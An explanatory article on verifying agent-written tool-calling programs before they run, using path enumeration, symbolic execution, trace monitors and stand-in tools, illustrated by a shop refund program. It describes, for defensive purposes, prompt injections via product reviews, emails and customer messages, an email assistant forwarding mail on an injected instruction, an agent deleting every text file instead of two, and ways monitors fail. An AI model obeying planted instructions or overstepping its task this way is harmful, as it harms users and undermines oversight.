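# Verifying agent-written code by running every path on chosen test values

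## What it means to verify a program by running every path

Running every path is a way to check a program before anyone relies on it. As a program runs, it makes decisions, such as whether a number is over a limit or which step to take for a given status. Each possible sequence of decisions is a path. If there are finitely many paths, a checker can list them all, find input values that lead the program down each one, run the program on those values and examine what it does. Computer scientists worked out the idea in the 1970s. It is now relevant to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools (functions that read a mailbox, fetch a record or move money). Some agents write a small program that makes the calls, and before that program runs on real accounts, someone has to decide whether it can break a safety rule.

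### Why an agent would write a program

Many agents work in a loop instead. The model reads the current state, chooses one tool call, reads the result and chooses the next call, until the task is done. This pattern is usually called ReAct, from "reasoning and acting". Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* that it is the wrong default for agents that use websites. A shop page mixes the seller's listing with customer reviews and advertisements, and in a loop the model reads all of that text as it chooses its next action. Anyone who can post a review can therefore plant an instruction there, an attack known as prompt injection.

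The proposed alternative is for the model to write the whole program from the user's request before it sees any page content. An ordinary interpreter then runs the program. A hostile review can still change a value or affect which branch the program takes, but it cannot add a call that the program does not contain. A second argument is cost, because a looping agent works out the same checkout procedure again every time, with a model call at each step.

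It is less certain how many tasks allow this. Piet and colleagues went through WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites such as shops and forums, and judged all the tasks compatible with the approach. They thought 81% could be done by a purely static program, which makes no model calls at run time. These figures come from analyzing the tasks rather than running an agent, and they assume that websites offer suitable tools, which most don't today. A browser click can open a product or submit a purchase depending on the page, so checking a program made of clicks would reveal very little. Piet and colleagues also allow for the loop in tasks that need open-ended exploration or whose instructions only turn up along the way.

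A program can be checked before it runs because its full text already exists, including the branches that a given run will not take. When an agent chooses its tool calls one at a time in a loop, nobody can inspect the third call in advance because the model has not chosen it yet. Meijer (2025), in *Guardians of the Agents*, argues for checking first with the example of an email assistant. The user wants a summary of her mailbox, but one message contains an instruction to forward the summary to an outside address, and the assistant obeys. A monitor that watches tool calls can interrupt this, but because it reacts to events, some damage may already have occurred. Meijer proposes that agents "generate, verify, then execute". He concedes that nobody has formally measured how writing a plan first affects the quality of an agent's answers, though he sees strong signs that it helps.

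Meijer proposes using static analysers and theorem provers for the middle step, which examine a program's text without running it. Running every path is another way to do that step. The checker runs the real program but replaces its tools with stand-ins, which record each call and return scripted answers.

### The refund program

Suppose a shop's support agent has to deal with refund requests and writes this:

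```python
def handle_refund(order_id):
    order = get_order(order_id)
    if order.status == "lost":
        refund(order_id, order.amount)
    elif order.status == "delivered" and order.age <= 30:
        if order.amount <= 10_000:
            refund(order_id, order.amount)
        else:
            ask_human(order_id)
    else:
        send_refusal(order_id)
```

The tool `get_order` returns a status (delivered, shipped or lost), an amount between 0 and 50,000 cents, and an age between 0 and 365 days. A lost order gets a full refund. A delivered order at most 30 days old gets a refund if the amount is at most 10,000 cents. If the amount is higher, the program hands the order to a human and stops. Every other order gets a refusal notice.

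The shop has two rules:

- No refund over 10,000 cents without prior human approval.
- No refund larger than the order's amount.

A program's *input* is everything from outside that can affect what it does. Here that is mostly the answer from `get_order`. The program only passes the order number along, while the status, amount and age determine what it does. A *branch condition* is a test that determines which way the program goes, and this program has four: the status is "lost", the status is "delivered", the age is at most 30, and the amount is at most 10,000. Two of them are joined by an `and`, but they are separate decisions because Python skips the right part if the left is false.

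A *path* is one complete sequence of branch decisions from start to end, and its *path condition* is the conjunction of everything an input must satisfy to follow it. With the parts of the `and` counted separately there are five:

| Path | Path condition | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lost | refunds the full amount |
| 2 | delivered, age at most 30, amount at most 10,000 | refunds the full amount |
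| 3 | delivered, age at most 30, amount over 10,000 | hands the case to a human |
| 4 | delivered, age over 30 | sends a refusal |
| 5 | shipped | sends a refusal |

A *trace* is the ordered record of one run's tool calls, with their arguments and answers. For a lost order of 24,000 cents, the trace has two entries: a call to `get_order` with its answer, then a call to `refund` for 24,000 cents. Both of the shop's rules are statements about traces, since each forbids a certain kind of call, either always or unless another call comes before it.

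That trace breaks the first rule, because the program refunds lost orders in full, whatever the amount, without human approval. A careful reader will probably spot this in a dozen lines of code, but a checker could run each of the five paths once and find no violation. This is because a lost order of 4,000 cents also follows path 1, and its trace does not violate the rule. To catch the fault, the checker has to split path 1 at the rule's threshold of 10,000 cents. Each half is a *cell*, a set of inputs that follow the same path and lie on the same side of every threshold in the rule.

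### Dijkstra's remark, and when it does not apply

The standard objection to this approach comes from Dijkstra (1970). In *Notes on Structured Programming*, he considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. One could in principle try all 2<sup>54</sup> multiplications, but at some tens of microseconds each, that would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform only a negligible fraction of these in its lifetime, and a tester can also try only a negligible fraction, so testing may miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra concluded that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

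Dijkstra's remark, usually quoted without its argument, is a corollary to his discussion of black boxes, mechanisms that a tester can feed and observe but not open. He proposes using the mechanism's internal structure instead. A few pages later he does this by hand for a fragment with two statements. The first halves a number *dd*, and the second subtracts *dd* from *r* if *dd* is at most *r*. He wants to show that if 0 ≤ *r* < *dd* holds before the fragment runs, it also holds afterwards. After the halving, *r* is less than 2*dd*. If *dd* ≤ *r*, the subtraction brings *r* below *dd* without making it negative. If *dd* > *r*, the program skips the subtraction, and *r* is already small enough. The two path conditions together cover every pair of numbers the fragment can receive. Dijkstra called this kind of reasoning enumeration. To reason about loops, he knew of no adequate method except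 mathematical induction.

The refund program has far fewer inputs than the multiplier. With whole cents and whole days, it has 3 × 50,001 × 366 inputs, just under 55 million. At a millisecond per run, a computer could try them all in about fifteen hours and settle both rules by brute force. This quickly becomes impractical for larger programs. A program that looks at two such orders together has about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> inputs, which would take the same computer over 90,000 years. Random sampling is no substitute, because it can easily miss a rare error. If the agent had written 10,001 instead of 10,000 in its last comparison, the program would break the first rule only for delivered orders of exactly 10,001 cents and at most 30 days old, which are 31 inputs, or about one in 1.8 million.

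Dijkstra's remark does not apply when the runs cover every case that matters, which requires three things. Every input must belong to a group that has at least one run. Within a group, either all inputs break the rule or none do. And the same input must always produce the same trace. Trying all 55 million inputs meets the first two requirements trivially, because each input is its own group. Using cells meets them with a handful of runs, if someone can show from the program's text that the cells include every input and that no cell mixes inputs that break the rule with inputs that don't.

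The third requirement is easy to overlook. In *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) prove a stronger version of Dijkstra's remark, which holds however few inputs there are. Sampling a black box shows a tester some of the system's behaviours, but black-box testing alone cannot establish that there are no others. They call a requirement that forbids behaviour a prohibition, and they show that black-box tests cannot verify a prohibition unless it is trivial (satisfied by every system or by none). Both refund rules are prohibitions. Even after 55 million clean runs, a tester who could not see the code would have to assume that a second run on the same order would go the same way. Someone who has the code can check that it uses no clock or random numbers. A single run may be enough, however, to verify a requirement that the system *can* do something, such as issue a refund.

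### From test selection to symbolic execution

Five years after Dijkstra's notes, John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors in a program. The proof depends on a definition of when a test is reliable and valid, and the theorem is useful in practice only to someone who can show that a given test is reliable. Goodenough and Gerhart also argue, by example, that exercising every statement, predicate or path is usually not enough. Path 1 of the refund program is a small example of this. In 1976 William Howden proved that no effective procedure can produce a reliable set of tests for every program, and then described classes of programs and errors for which path testing is reliable.

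These results still left testers to find by hand the conditions that define the cases. King (1976), in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, showed how to automate that. *Symbolic execution* means running a program on symbols in place of values. The refund program would receive an order with status *s*, amount *a* and age *d*, where *a* stands for any amount. The execution keeps a path condition, which starts as "true". At each branch, it checks whether the path condition implies the test or its negation. If it implies either one, the run continues in that direction. If it implies neither, some inputs go one way and some the other, so the execution forks into two copies, one adding the test to its path condition and the other adding the negation.

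In the refund program, nothing is known about *s* at the start, so execution forks at the first branch. The copy with *s* = lost ends in a refund of *a*. The other copy forks at "delivered", then at *d* ≤ 30, then at *a* ≤ 10,000. These four forks produce five paths, one for each row of the table. If the agent had added a pointless test under path 3 for whether the amount is below 5,000, execution would not fork again, because the path condition already requires the amount to be over 10,000. The code would then contain a sixth path that no input can follow, called an *infeasible path*.

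King's system, EFFIGY, ran at IBM and executed programs written in a simple language in the style of PL/I. One of his examples is a binary search for a value in a sorted array of five elements. When the value and all five elements are left as symbols, the execution can end in eleven ways. In five, the search finds the value, and in the other six, the value is missing and falls before, between or after the elements. Together, these eleven cases cover every such array. King also states that running a program on numbers gives the same result as running it on symbols and then substituting the numbers.

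To decide whether one condition implies another, a checker uses a *solver*, a program that finds values meeting a logical condition or shows that there are none. Z3 is a well-known example. In course notes from the University of Washington (2026), the checker uses the solver at the end of each path to search for an input that satisfies the path condition and breaks the rule. The solver either finds such an input, which is a counterexample, or shows that none exists, or returns "unknown", which leaves open whether that path can break the rule.

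The first rule fails on path 1 because *s* can be lost while *a* is over 10,000 and at most 50,000. The solver might return 24,000 for *a*. On paths 1 and 2, the refund is the order's amount, so breaking the second rule would require *a* > *a*, which no value satisfies. Paths 3, 4 and 5 issue no refund, so the second rule holds for every order that `get_order` can return.

King wrote that if the tree of forks is finite and someone has written down what counts as correct, exhaustive symbolic execution and a proof of correctness are "exactly the same process". He acknowledged that for most programs the tree is infinite. His example is a procedure that raises a number to the power *y* by looping *y* times, where *y* can be anything. He also assumed integers of unlimited size. The course notes show why that matters with an absolute value function that returns −*x* when *x* is negative. In 32-bit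 arithmetic, this path gives the wrong result for only one number, −2,147,483,648, whose negation wraps round to itself, so a test with −5 follows the same path and still passes.

### Three strengths of claim

A report that a program passed its checks can mean three things. The weakest is that the tests passed, meaning that no trace broke the rule on the inputs tested. One run down each of the refund program's five paths can produce this result for the first rule, even though that rule is false.

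A stronger claim is that the rule holds within a *bound*, a limit on loop rounds, input length, tool calls or steps that makes the set of paths finite. If the checker follows a loop for at most *k* rounds and finds no violation on any feasible path, then no run with at most *k* rounds violates the rule, but longer runs might. Suppose the agent repairs its program so that it never refunds more than 10,000 cents on one order without approval, then puts it in a loop over a list of orders. The shop also forbids automatic refunds of more than 100,000 cents in total per run. A checker with a bound of ten orders will correctly find no violation within that bound, but a run with eleven orders can break the rule.

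A bounded check establishes the strongest claim, that the rule holds for every input, when no input can keep any loop running past the bound. The University of Washington notes call this saturation. Their example is a function that adds up the numbers to *n*. The check saturates if *n* is capped at 5, but without the cap it never does, at any depth. In the shop's case, a tool that never returns more than ten orders would make the bounded result hold for every input. The original refund program has no loops, so the five paths are all it has. Restricting the language in which agents write can guarantee in advance that a program has finitely many paths. Under suitable conditions, one concrete run per cell then supports the same claim as the solver's symbolic reasoning.

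"Every input" still means every input that the checker's assumptions allow. The course notes treat a sensor reading or a network response as an unknown value and then assume a range for it, such as −50 to 200 for a temperature. The check does not cover values outside that range. For the refund program, the assumption is that `get_order` returns one of three statuses, an amount of at most 50,000 cents and an age of at most 365 days. If the shop later sells an item for 60,000 cents, the check will not have covered orders for it.

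## Writing the safety rule and replacing the tools with stand-ins

Before the first run, someone has to write a precise version of each rule and replace the tools with stand-ins so that no test moves real money. A mistake in a rule or a stand-in can let a faulty program pass every run.

### From a sentence to a monitor

A *monitor* is a procedure that reads a trace one tool call at a time, keeps what it needs from earlier calls and reports the first call that breaks the rule. Meijer draws a monitor for his email assistant as an automaton that moves from a compliant state to an error state if the assistant sends mail to an outside domain.

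The shop's first rule, no refund over 10,000 cents without prior human approval, doesn't define an approval or settle whether approval for one order covers another. Suppose `ask_human` returns the human's decision (the refund program ignores it, because it stops there). The shop can then require that `ask_human` has returned "approved" for the same order number. For the rule that no refund may exceed the order's amount, it can use the amount that `get_order` last returned. This monitor checks both:

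```python
def first_violation(trace):
    amount = {}       # order number -> amount from get_order
    approved = set()  # order numbers that a human approved
    for i, (tool, args, answer) in enumerate(trace):
        if tool == "refund":
            order_id, cents = args
            if cents > 10_000 and order_id not in approved:
                return i, "approval rule"
            if cents > amount.get(order_id, 0):
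                return i, "amount rule"
        elif tool == "get_order" and not isinstance(answer, Exception):
            amount[args[0]] = answer.amount
        elif tool == "ask_human" and answer == "approved":
            approved.add(args[0])
    return None
```

For the lost order of 24,000 cents, the monitor stores the amount at entry 0. At entry 1 it finds a refund over 10,000 cents with no approval and returns `(1, "approval rule")`. For a lost order of 4,000 cents it returns `None`. If a program refunds an order without looking it up, the monitor treats the amount as zero and reports a violation, because the trace contains no amount to compare with the refund.

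Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write such rules in a temporal logic. In their notation the approval rule is

□ ∀*o*, *c*. (refund(*o*, *c*) ∧ *c* > 10,000 → ⧫ approved(*o*))

where □ means "at every point in the trace" and ⧫ means "now or at some earlier point". The order number *o* appears on both sides of the arrow, which ties each approval to its own order. A rule language that judges each call in isolation can't express this. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use a language model to translate prose policies into Cedar, an authorization language. Cedar is stateless, and they leave rules about the order of calls to future work.

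Both refund rules are safety properties, because once a call has broken one, no later call can undo the violation. "Send a confirmation after every refund" is not a safety property, because a missing confirmation may still come. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) judge such rules at the end of a session. They use the same monitors to block live calls and to grade recorded traces. For safety properties, they prove that the two uses agree whenever the environment behaved as assumed.

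A precise rule can still be too weak. A program that refunds an order of 8,000 cents twice passes the monitor above, since neither refund is too large on its own. To forbid this, the shop must apply the amount rule to the total refunded on each order.

Whoever writes the monitor should work from the shop's policy, not from the program. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) looked at cases in which a specification written by a language model let faulty code pass verification. The faulty code had misled each of the three models tested in more than half of that model's cases (82% for GPT-5.5). In the rest, the specification was merely too weak.

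The monitor should also match tools by their exact names. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools by keyword, and their keyword for detecting approvals, "ack", at first matched unrelated Slack tools.

### Deleting two files

In Meijer's proposal, the agent writes its program as a list of steps in JSON. Each step names a function, its arguments, a label for the result and the next step. Under one of his policies, text from fetched mail must not reach the body of an email to an outside address. A static analyser such as CodeQL can search the steps for a path that breaks this rule. This would catch a step that sends such text out, even if the agent added it because of a malicious instruction in a tool's description.

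For what a program should achieve, Meijer suggests *postconditions*, statements that must hold after it has run. In his example, a user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The tool `delete_file` accepts a pattern, so the agent writes a single call with `*.txt`, which is shorter than two calls. The postcondition is

foo.txt ∉ fileSystem ∧ bar.txt ∉ fileSystem

and the program meets it, although it has deleted every other text file too. The postcondition covers what must change but not what must stay the same. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 as the frame problem. The remedy is a *frame condition*, which requires everything else to stay unchanged.

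Meijer adds a frame condition to `delete_file`: files that don't match the pattern remain as they were. This alone doesn't rule out the agent's program, because the other text files do match `*.txt`. The program's own postcondition needs a frame condition as well:

∀*f* ∉ {foo.txt, bar.txt}: *f* exists afterwards if and only if it existed before

With this addition, the `*.txt` program fails. The condition on the tool is still useful, because a verifier that reasons from postconditions needs it to show that deleting the two files one by one removes no others. If the program might also overwrite files, the frame condition has to cover their contents too.

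A checker that runs the program needs a disk with a third text file, say `notes.txt`. If the disk holds only `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, the `*.txt` program does exactly what the user wanted. If `notes.txt` is also there, the monitor can report the call that removed it.

### Everything that counts as input

The contents of the disk are therefore an input, like the answer from `get_order`. Agent-written programs can have many kinds of input, and if the checker misses one, some behaviour goes untested.

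| Input | How it could affect a refund program |
|---|---|
| Arguments | The caller passes one order number, or a list of them |
| Tool answers | `get_order` returns a status, an amount and an age |
| Errors | `get_order` finds no such order |
| Timeouts | `refund` doesn't answer, though the money may have moved |
| Files | A list of blocked customers is full, empty or missing |
| The clock | The program works out the age from the order date and today's date |
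| Random numbers | The program picks one order in twenty for manual review |
| Model output | A model reads the customer's message and returns a value |

When a program uses a language model's output, the checker has to allow every value of the output's declared type. Suppose the agent adds a call `requested = read_amount(message)`, in which a language model reads the customer's message and returns the amount the customer wants back, a whole number from 0 to 50,000. The program then refunds that amount. Tests with ordinary messages would probably pass, but the customer can plant an instruction in the message, and nothing in the program's text limits the model's output beyond its declared type. The model could return 50,000 for an order of 4,000 cents, which would break the amount rule. If the program first checks that `requested` is at most `order.amount`, the rule holds whatever the message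 contains and whichever model reads it.

*FCP* (Shashank, 2026) takes the same approach to agents that choose their calls in a loop. It describes the Formal Context Protocol, a system for checking AI-written code, agents, hardware designs and text against the original request. The system puts no constraints on the call the model proposes, then classifies each rule. A rule is *enforced* if it holds for every possible proposal, *delegated* if it holds only when the model's proposals respect it, and *broken* otherwise. The amount rule is delegated in the program with `read_amount`, and the extra check makes it enforced.

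The declared type determines how many cases this freedom adds. A model that must choose among three refund reasons adds three, while free text adds infinitely many unless the checker limits its length. The real system must also reject any answer outside the type. Otherwise, the model can return a value that no run has covered.

### How a stand-in works

For code that acts through a service, FCP's stand-in treats the recorded calls as the program's outputs and the scripted answers as its inputs. A simple version for the refund program looks like this:

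```python
class DidNotFinish(BaseException):
    pass

class StandIn:
    def __init__(self, script, max_calls):
        self.script = {t: iter(answers) for t, answers in script.items()}
        self.max_calls = max_calls
        self.trace = []

    def call(self, tool, *args):
        if len(self.trace) == self.max_calls:
            raise DidNotFinish
        answer = next(self.script[tool])
        self.trace.append((tool, args, answer))
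        if isinstance(answer, Exception):
            raise answer
        return answer
```

During a check, `get_order` and the other three tool names each refer to a function that passes its argument to `call`. The refund program doesn't change. If the script for `get_order` contains a lost order of 24,000 cents, the program calls `refund` for 24,000, the stand-in records the call, and no money moves. The monitor then reads `trace`.

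The cap on calls handles programs that keep retrying. FCP stops a run that exceeds the cap and marks it as unfinished. Without the cap, a requirement to retry until a payment succeeds could never fail, because the run would never end. For a safety rule, an unfinished run is inconclusive, since the next call could have been the forbidden one. `DidNotFinish` is a `BaseException` so that a retry loop with `except Exception` doesn't catch it and continue.

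FCP handles files similarly. When the program opens a file, FCP returns a stand-in handle and records each operation on it. Each run has its own virtual disk, but FCP doesn't model what the files contain. Verifying a program that saves an amount to a file and later reads it back to decide on a refund requires a virtual disk that does.

The same design works with symbolic execution. FCP then treats each scripted answer as an unknown value, and the path forks if the answer could be an error. *Soteria* (2026) does not run the tools at all. It gives each tool a contract, checks that every call in an agent's plan meets the tool's precondition, and assumes only that the answer satisfies the tool's postcondition.

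In every version, the stand-in must be able to return anything the real tool can, or the checker may miss real violations. If it can also return answers the real tool can't, the checker may report violations that would never happen. Sometimes the extra answers are deliberate. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) places a gateway between an agent and its tools. The gateway can change a tool's answer to imitate a tool that an attacker has taken over.

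### A rule that never triggers

Suppose the shop's `refund` tool takes dollars, but the person who wrote the monitor assumed cents. No order is worth more than 500 dollars, so the monitor never finds a refund over 10,000, and every program passes the approval rule. The rule holds *vacuously*, meaning that it passes because the situation it covers never occurs. *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying chips, gives the example of a rule that every request must eventually receive a grant, which holds vacuously if the system never sends requests. Commercial model checkers now routinely test for vacuous rules, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), but the hand-written checks around AI agents have no equivalent test.

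FCP looks for a run that triggers the rule. It returns either an example or a proof that none exists, and in the second case it labels the rule vacuous. A checker that uses concrete runs can count how often each rule's trigger occurs. A count of zero isn't always a fault, though. If the agent repairs its program to send every order over 10,000 cents to a human, the program will never issue a large refund, which is what the shop wanted.

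The checker can test the monitor by running it on a program known to break the rule, such as the original refund program. If `refund` takes dollars and the program converts the amount correctly, the trace for the lost order of 24,000 cents contains a refund of 240. The monitor reports no violation, so it is clearly wrong. FCP automates a version of this test by changing one operator at a time in the code. If a change affects the program's behaviour but not the result of any rule, no rule covers that behaviour.

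The opposite problem occurs when approvals never appear in the traces. Kekatos and colleagues replayed 6,899 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, and found no approvals, because the user sends only one message at the start of each run and has no later chance to approve anything. Their five rules all required an earlier approval for a risky action, so they flagged every risky action. In the banking tasks, they fired on 79% of the harmless runs. To catch this problem, the test runs should include at least one large refund that passes because a human approved it.

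### A stand-in that cannot fail

Suppose the agent adds a retry to its program:

```python
try:
    refund(order_id, order.amount)
except TimeoutError:
    refund(order_id, order.amount)
```

If a refund goes through but the response is lost, a program that retries the call refunds the customer twice. A monitor that totals refunds per order would report the second call, provided it counts the refund that timed out. But if the script for `refund` contains only successes, the program never retries, so it passes.

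Mock tools often leave out failures of this kind, sometimes on purpose. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) uses mock personnel and server-management tools to test when agents should hold back from acting. Its scenarios mention only records that exist, so that no call fails from a bad lookup. This keeps the experiment clean, but a program certified against such tools would not have been tested on missing records.

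An `except` block that no run enters is one sign that the stand-in is too narrow. This sign won't appear if the program doesn't handle the error and would just stop halfway through its work. A more reliable check is to script every documented error at every call, plus one undocumented error. The shop can also check that the stand-in could have returned every answer recorded in the shop's logs of the real tool. If the logs contain a timeout and the script can't produce one, the stand-in is too narrow.

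### A tool that changes after the check

A stand-in that matches the real tool during the check can stop matching it later. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which servers publish each tool's definition, including its name, description and input format. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of these servers, found that the public registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions. Of the servers with several registered versions, 40.6% had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifier.

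The simplest protection is to store a digest of each tool's definition with the certificate (the record of what the check established and what it assumed) and to repeat the check when the digest changes. This causes some unnecessary work. Of the 2,004 re-approvals that *SchemaCaps* (2026) counted under this policy for a collection of existing tools, 807 came from changes to only a title or description. Ignoring those edits is risky, though, because a server can change a tool's behaviour at the same time as its description. Of the six MCP clients and related tools whose behaviour *SchemaCaps* could establish, none prompts for new approval when a tool's input format becomes broader.

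A digest of a tool's definition can't detect a change in the tool's behaviour if the definition stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools changed their behaviour, but none of the servers' reported version numbers changed. Replaying recorded requests and comparing the answers can reveal some of these changes. A rule that compared up to 32 requests per tool rejected three of the seven changed tools. The shop can safely replay calls to `get_order`, but it would need a test account to replay calls to `refund`.

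The remaining protection is to keep the monitor on during real runs. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that holds each call, computes the state that would follow, and lets the call through only if the policy allows that state. The monitor can check the assumptions about the tools in the same way. Xiao and colleagues report a failed assumption separately from a violation by the agent. If `get_order` returns an amount above the assumed maximum of 50,000 cents, the monitor can stop the run before any refund, even though the program has broken no rule. It can't undo calls that have already gone through, so if the program is working through a list of orders, the earlier refunds stand.

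## Restricting the language so that the number of paths is finite

The refund program has only five paths because it contains no loops and calls nothing except its four tools. In ordinary Python, an agent can also write a program with infinitely many paths, or one whose paths nobody can list by reading it. The usual remedy is to restrict the agent to a smaller language, though this rules out some tasks.

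### What makes paths endless or unreadable

Suppose a customer wants a refund on an order that is still in transit, and the agent decides to wait for it to arrive:

```python
while get_order(order_id).status == "shipped":
    wait_one_day()
```

A loop with no limit can run any number of times, and each number of rounds is a separate path. A restricted language can require a maximum, such as 30 rounds, after which the program has to do something else.

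Recursion can cause the same problem without a loop. A function that handles the first order in a list and then calls itself on the rest has a path for every length of list. Some languages forbid recursion. *ControlsDSL* (Alair, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language that Amazon Web Services uses to check its customers' cloud settings, in which no definition may call itself, even indirectly. Others limit how deeply function calls can nest. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Capital One that runs AI-written Python under restrictions, with a limit of 20 nested calls in the test configuration.

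A limit doesn't help with code that a program builds as it runs. If the program contains `exec(order.note)`, it runs whatever text is in the order's note, and that text doesn't exist yet when the checker reads the program. A restricted language has to forbid such code outright. Piet and colleagues disable `exec`, `eval` and everything equivalent in their proposed runtime. They point out that an agent able to call arbitrary sub-agents and execute their output would be back in the ReAct loop.

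Reflection, where a running program looks up its own parts by name, causes a milder version of the same problem. The line `getattr(tools, action)(order_id)` calls whichever tool `action` names. If that name comes from a customer's message, the customer picks the tool. If the language bans reflection, the agent has to write a branch for each tool it might need, and the checker can count those branches.

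A program could bypass the check by using a library call such as `requests.post` to contact the payment service directly. The stand-ins would not record the call, so the monitor could not check it. The language therefore needs a list of permitted functions. Functions that only compute, such as `len` and `max`, can stay as they are. Anything that reads or changes the outside world, including the clock and the random number generator, has to become a tool, so that its results count as inputs.

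Shinde and colleagues tested STELP on 470 code samples with deliberately inserted faults. It blocked all of them, 311 because they called a function that wasn't on its list of permitted functions. However, the list includes Python's `random` module, so a permitted program can behave differently on two runs with the same input. An exhaustive checker, which STELP isn't meant to be, would have to remove `random` or turn it into a tool.

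Concurrency multiplies the possible orders of events. If two workers make three tool calls each, the calls can interleave in 20 ways. With ten calls each, there are 184,756 ways. The order can matter. For example, if the shop has 10,000 cents left in its refund budget, both workers might read that figure before either pays out, and then each refund 8,000. The simplest solution is to forbid concurrency and make one call at a time. If this is too slow, the shop can offer a tool that takes a list of order numbers and looks them all up in parallel, which counts as a single call in the program.

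### Counting the paths

The path counts of two pieces of code multiply when the pieces run one after the other, and add when they are the two sides of an `if`. A sequence of *k* independent yes/no branches therefore gives 2<sup>*k*</sup> paths, which is 1,024 for ten branches and more than a billion for thirty. Nested branches give far fewer paths. The refund program's four branch conditions would give 16 paths if they were independent and came one after another, but it has only five, because the program reaches most of them only if an earlier one went a particular way.

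For a loop with at most *n* rounds, let *c* be the number of paths through the body that continue to the next round, and *e* the number that leave the loop early. The total is

*e*(1 + *c* + *c*<sup>2</sup> + … + *c*<sup>*n*−1</sup>) + *c*<sup>*n*</sup>

A retry loop capped at three attempts has *n* = 3, with one way to continue (the call fails) and one way to leave (it succeeds). It has four paths: success on the first, second or third attempt, or three failures. If the program handles a timeout differently from a server error, there are two ways to continue, and the number of paths rises to 15.

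Now suppose the agent puts the refund program in a loop over a list of orders. Each order can take any of the five paths, so a list of *m* orders has 5<sup>*m*</sup>. For lists of 0 to 10 orders, the total is

1 + 5 + 5<sup>2</sup> + … + 5<sup>10</sup> = (5<sup>11</sup> − 1) / 4 = 12,207,031

At a millisecond per run, running each path once would take less than three and a half hours. Allowing an eleventh order would raise this to about 17 hours, and allowing twenty would raise it to almost 3,800 years. Small additions to the loop body also add a lot of time. If the program tries each refund up to three times, the two paths that issue refunds become eight, and the body has 11 paths in all. Lists of up to ten orders then have over 28 billion paths, which would take eleven months to run.

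These formulas give upper limits, because some of the paths they count may be infeasible. ControlsDSL lists what Alair and colleagues call scenarios, each a path condition with its result. For 86 checks that Amazon had translated from Python and Java, it listed 1,279 main scenarios, and a solver showed that 142 were infeasible. In one check, half of the 141 scenarios were infeasible.

### Assumed and enforced bounds

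Checking lists of up to ten orders covers every list length that can occur only if something in the real system enforces that bound by preventing the program from handling an eleventh order. If the shop can still give the program a longer list, the bound is only an assumption.

Bosque is a programming language designed for automated analysis. Its checker translates a program into formulas for the solver Z3 and assumes a limit on the size of collections, such as three elements, but doesn't fix the values in them. Without a size limit, the solver could search forever for an error that doesn't exist. One check tested whether removing a row from a small database always makes it smaller, and the solver found that this fails when the database is empty. After a correction to allow for empty databases, the check passed for all small databases.

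The limit relies on the *small-model hypothesis* that most bugs show up on small inputs. This is a reasonable way to look for bugs but a poor basis for a certificate. For example, the shop caps automatic refunds at 100,000 cents per run, and the repaired program can first exceed that cap at the eleventh order. A checker that stops at three elements will never find that violation, however many values it tries.

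A checker can sometimes remove an assumed bound afterwards. When ControlsDSL searches for an input that follows a given path, it first tries only short lists. If the solver finds no such input, the tool relaxes the limit to check whether it was the reason.

To enforce the bound, the shop can put the limit in the program itself:

```python
def handle_refunds(order_ids):
    if len(order_ids) > 10:
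        raise TooManyOrders
    for order_id in order_ids:
        handle_refund(order_id)
```

This adds one path, which makes no tool calls. The interpreter could instead stop the program when it reaches the eleventh order, but by then the first ten refunds may have gone out. STELP has a similar problem with forbidden calls, because it checks some of them only as the program reaches them. In one example from Shinde and colleagues, a program makes its permitted tool calls before STELP stops it at the last line, which tries to open a network socket. A checker that relies on stopping the program partway must also run it on lists that are too long, with the limit switched on, because a program that sorts its orders by amount, for instance, may handle the first ten of eleven differently from a list of ten.

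With a limit of ten orders per run, the shop must split 25 orders into three runs. Each run refunds at most 100,000 cents, but together they could refund 250,000. If the shop wants a daily limit, the monitor has to keep a record of earlier runs.

An enforced bound can also be too high to help. STELP's test configuration stops a loop after 100,000 rounds. If each round contains a single yes/no branch, there can be 2<sup>100,000</sup> paths, a number with more than 30,000 digits. The configuration also stops any program after 200 milliseconds, and programs will usually reach that limit first. However, a time limit stops the program at different points on fast and slow machines, so the same input can produce different traces. A checker should count rounds, tool calls or steps instead.

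### What five languages give up

Two more languages are useful for comparison. Starlark is a small dialect of Python that Google created for its build tool Bazel. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) presents a planning language designed for agents, in which a plan is a JSON list of steps. A step can call a tool, retrieve a stored result, ask an isolated language model to interpret some text, show something to the user, branch, or loop over a collection.

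| Language | What it excludes | Are there finitely many paths? | What an agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlark | `while`, recursion, catching errors | Only with a limit on list length | Waiting for an event, retrying a failed call |
| SPA's planning language | Arithmetic, the agent's own functions, open-ended loops | Only with a limit on list length | Computing amounts, keeping totals, retrying |
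| STELP's Python subset (test configuration) | `while True`, `exec`, `eval`, unlisted functions and modules | Yes, but often far too many to run | Opening files, using other libraries |
| Bosque | Loops, which it replaces with list operations such as `map` | Only within the checker's assumed limits | Few tasks, but large inputs go unchecked |
| ControlsDSL | Recursion, general loops, any effect on the outside world | Yes | Every task that has to change something |

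In both Starlark and SPA's language, a loop goes through a collection once and then ends. A run on a finite list therefore always finishes, but the list can be any length, so an exhaustive checker would still need an enforced limit.

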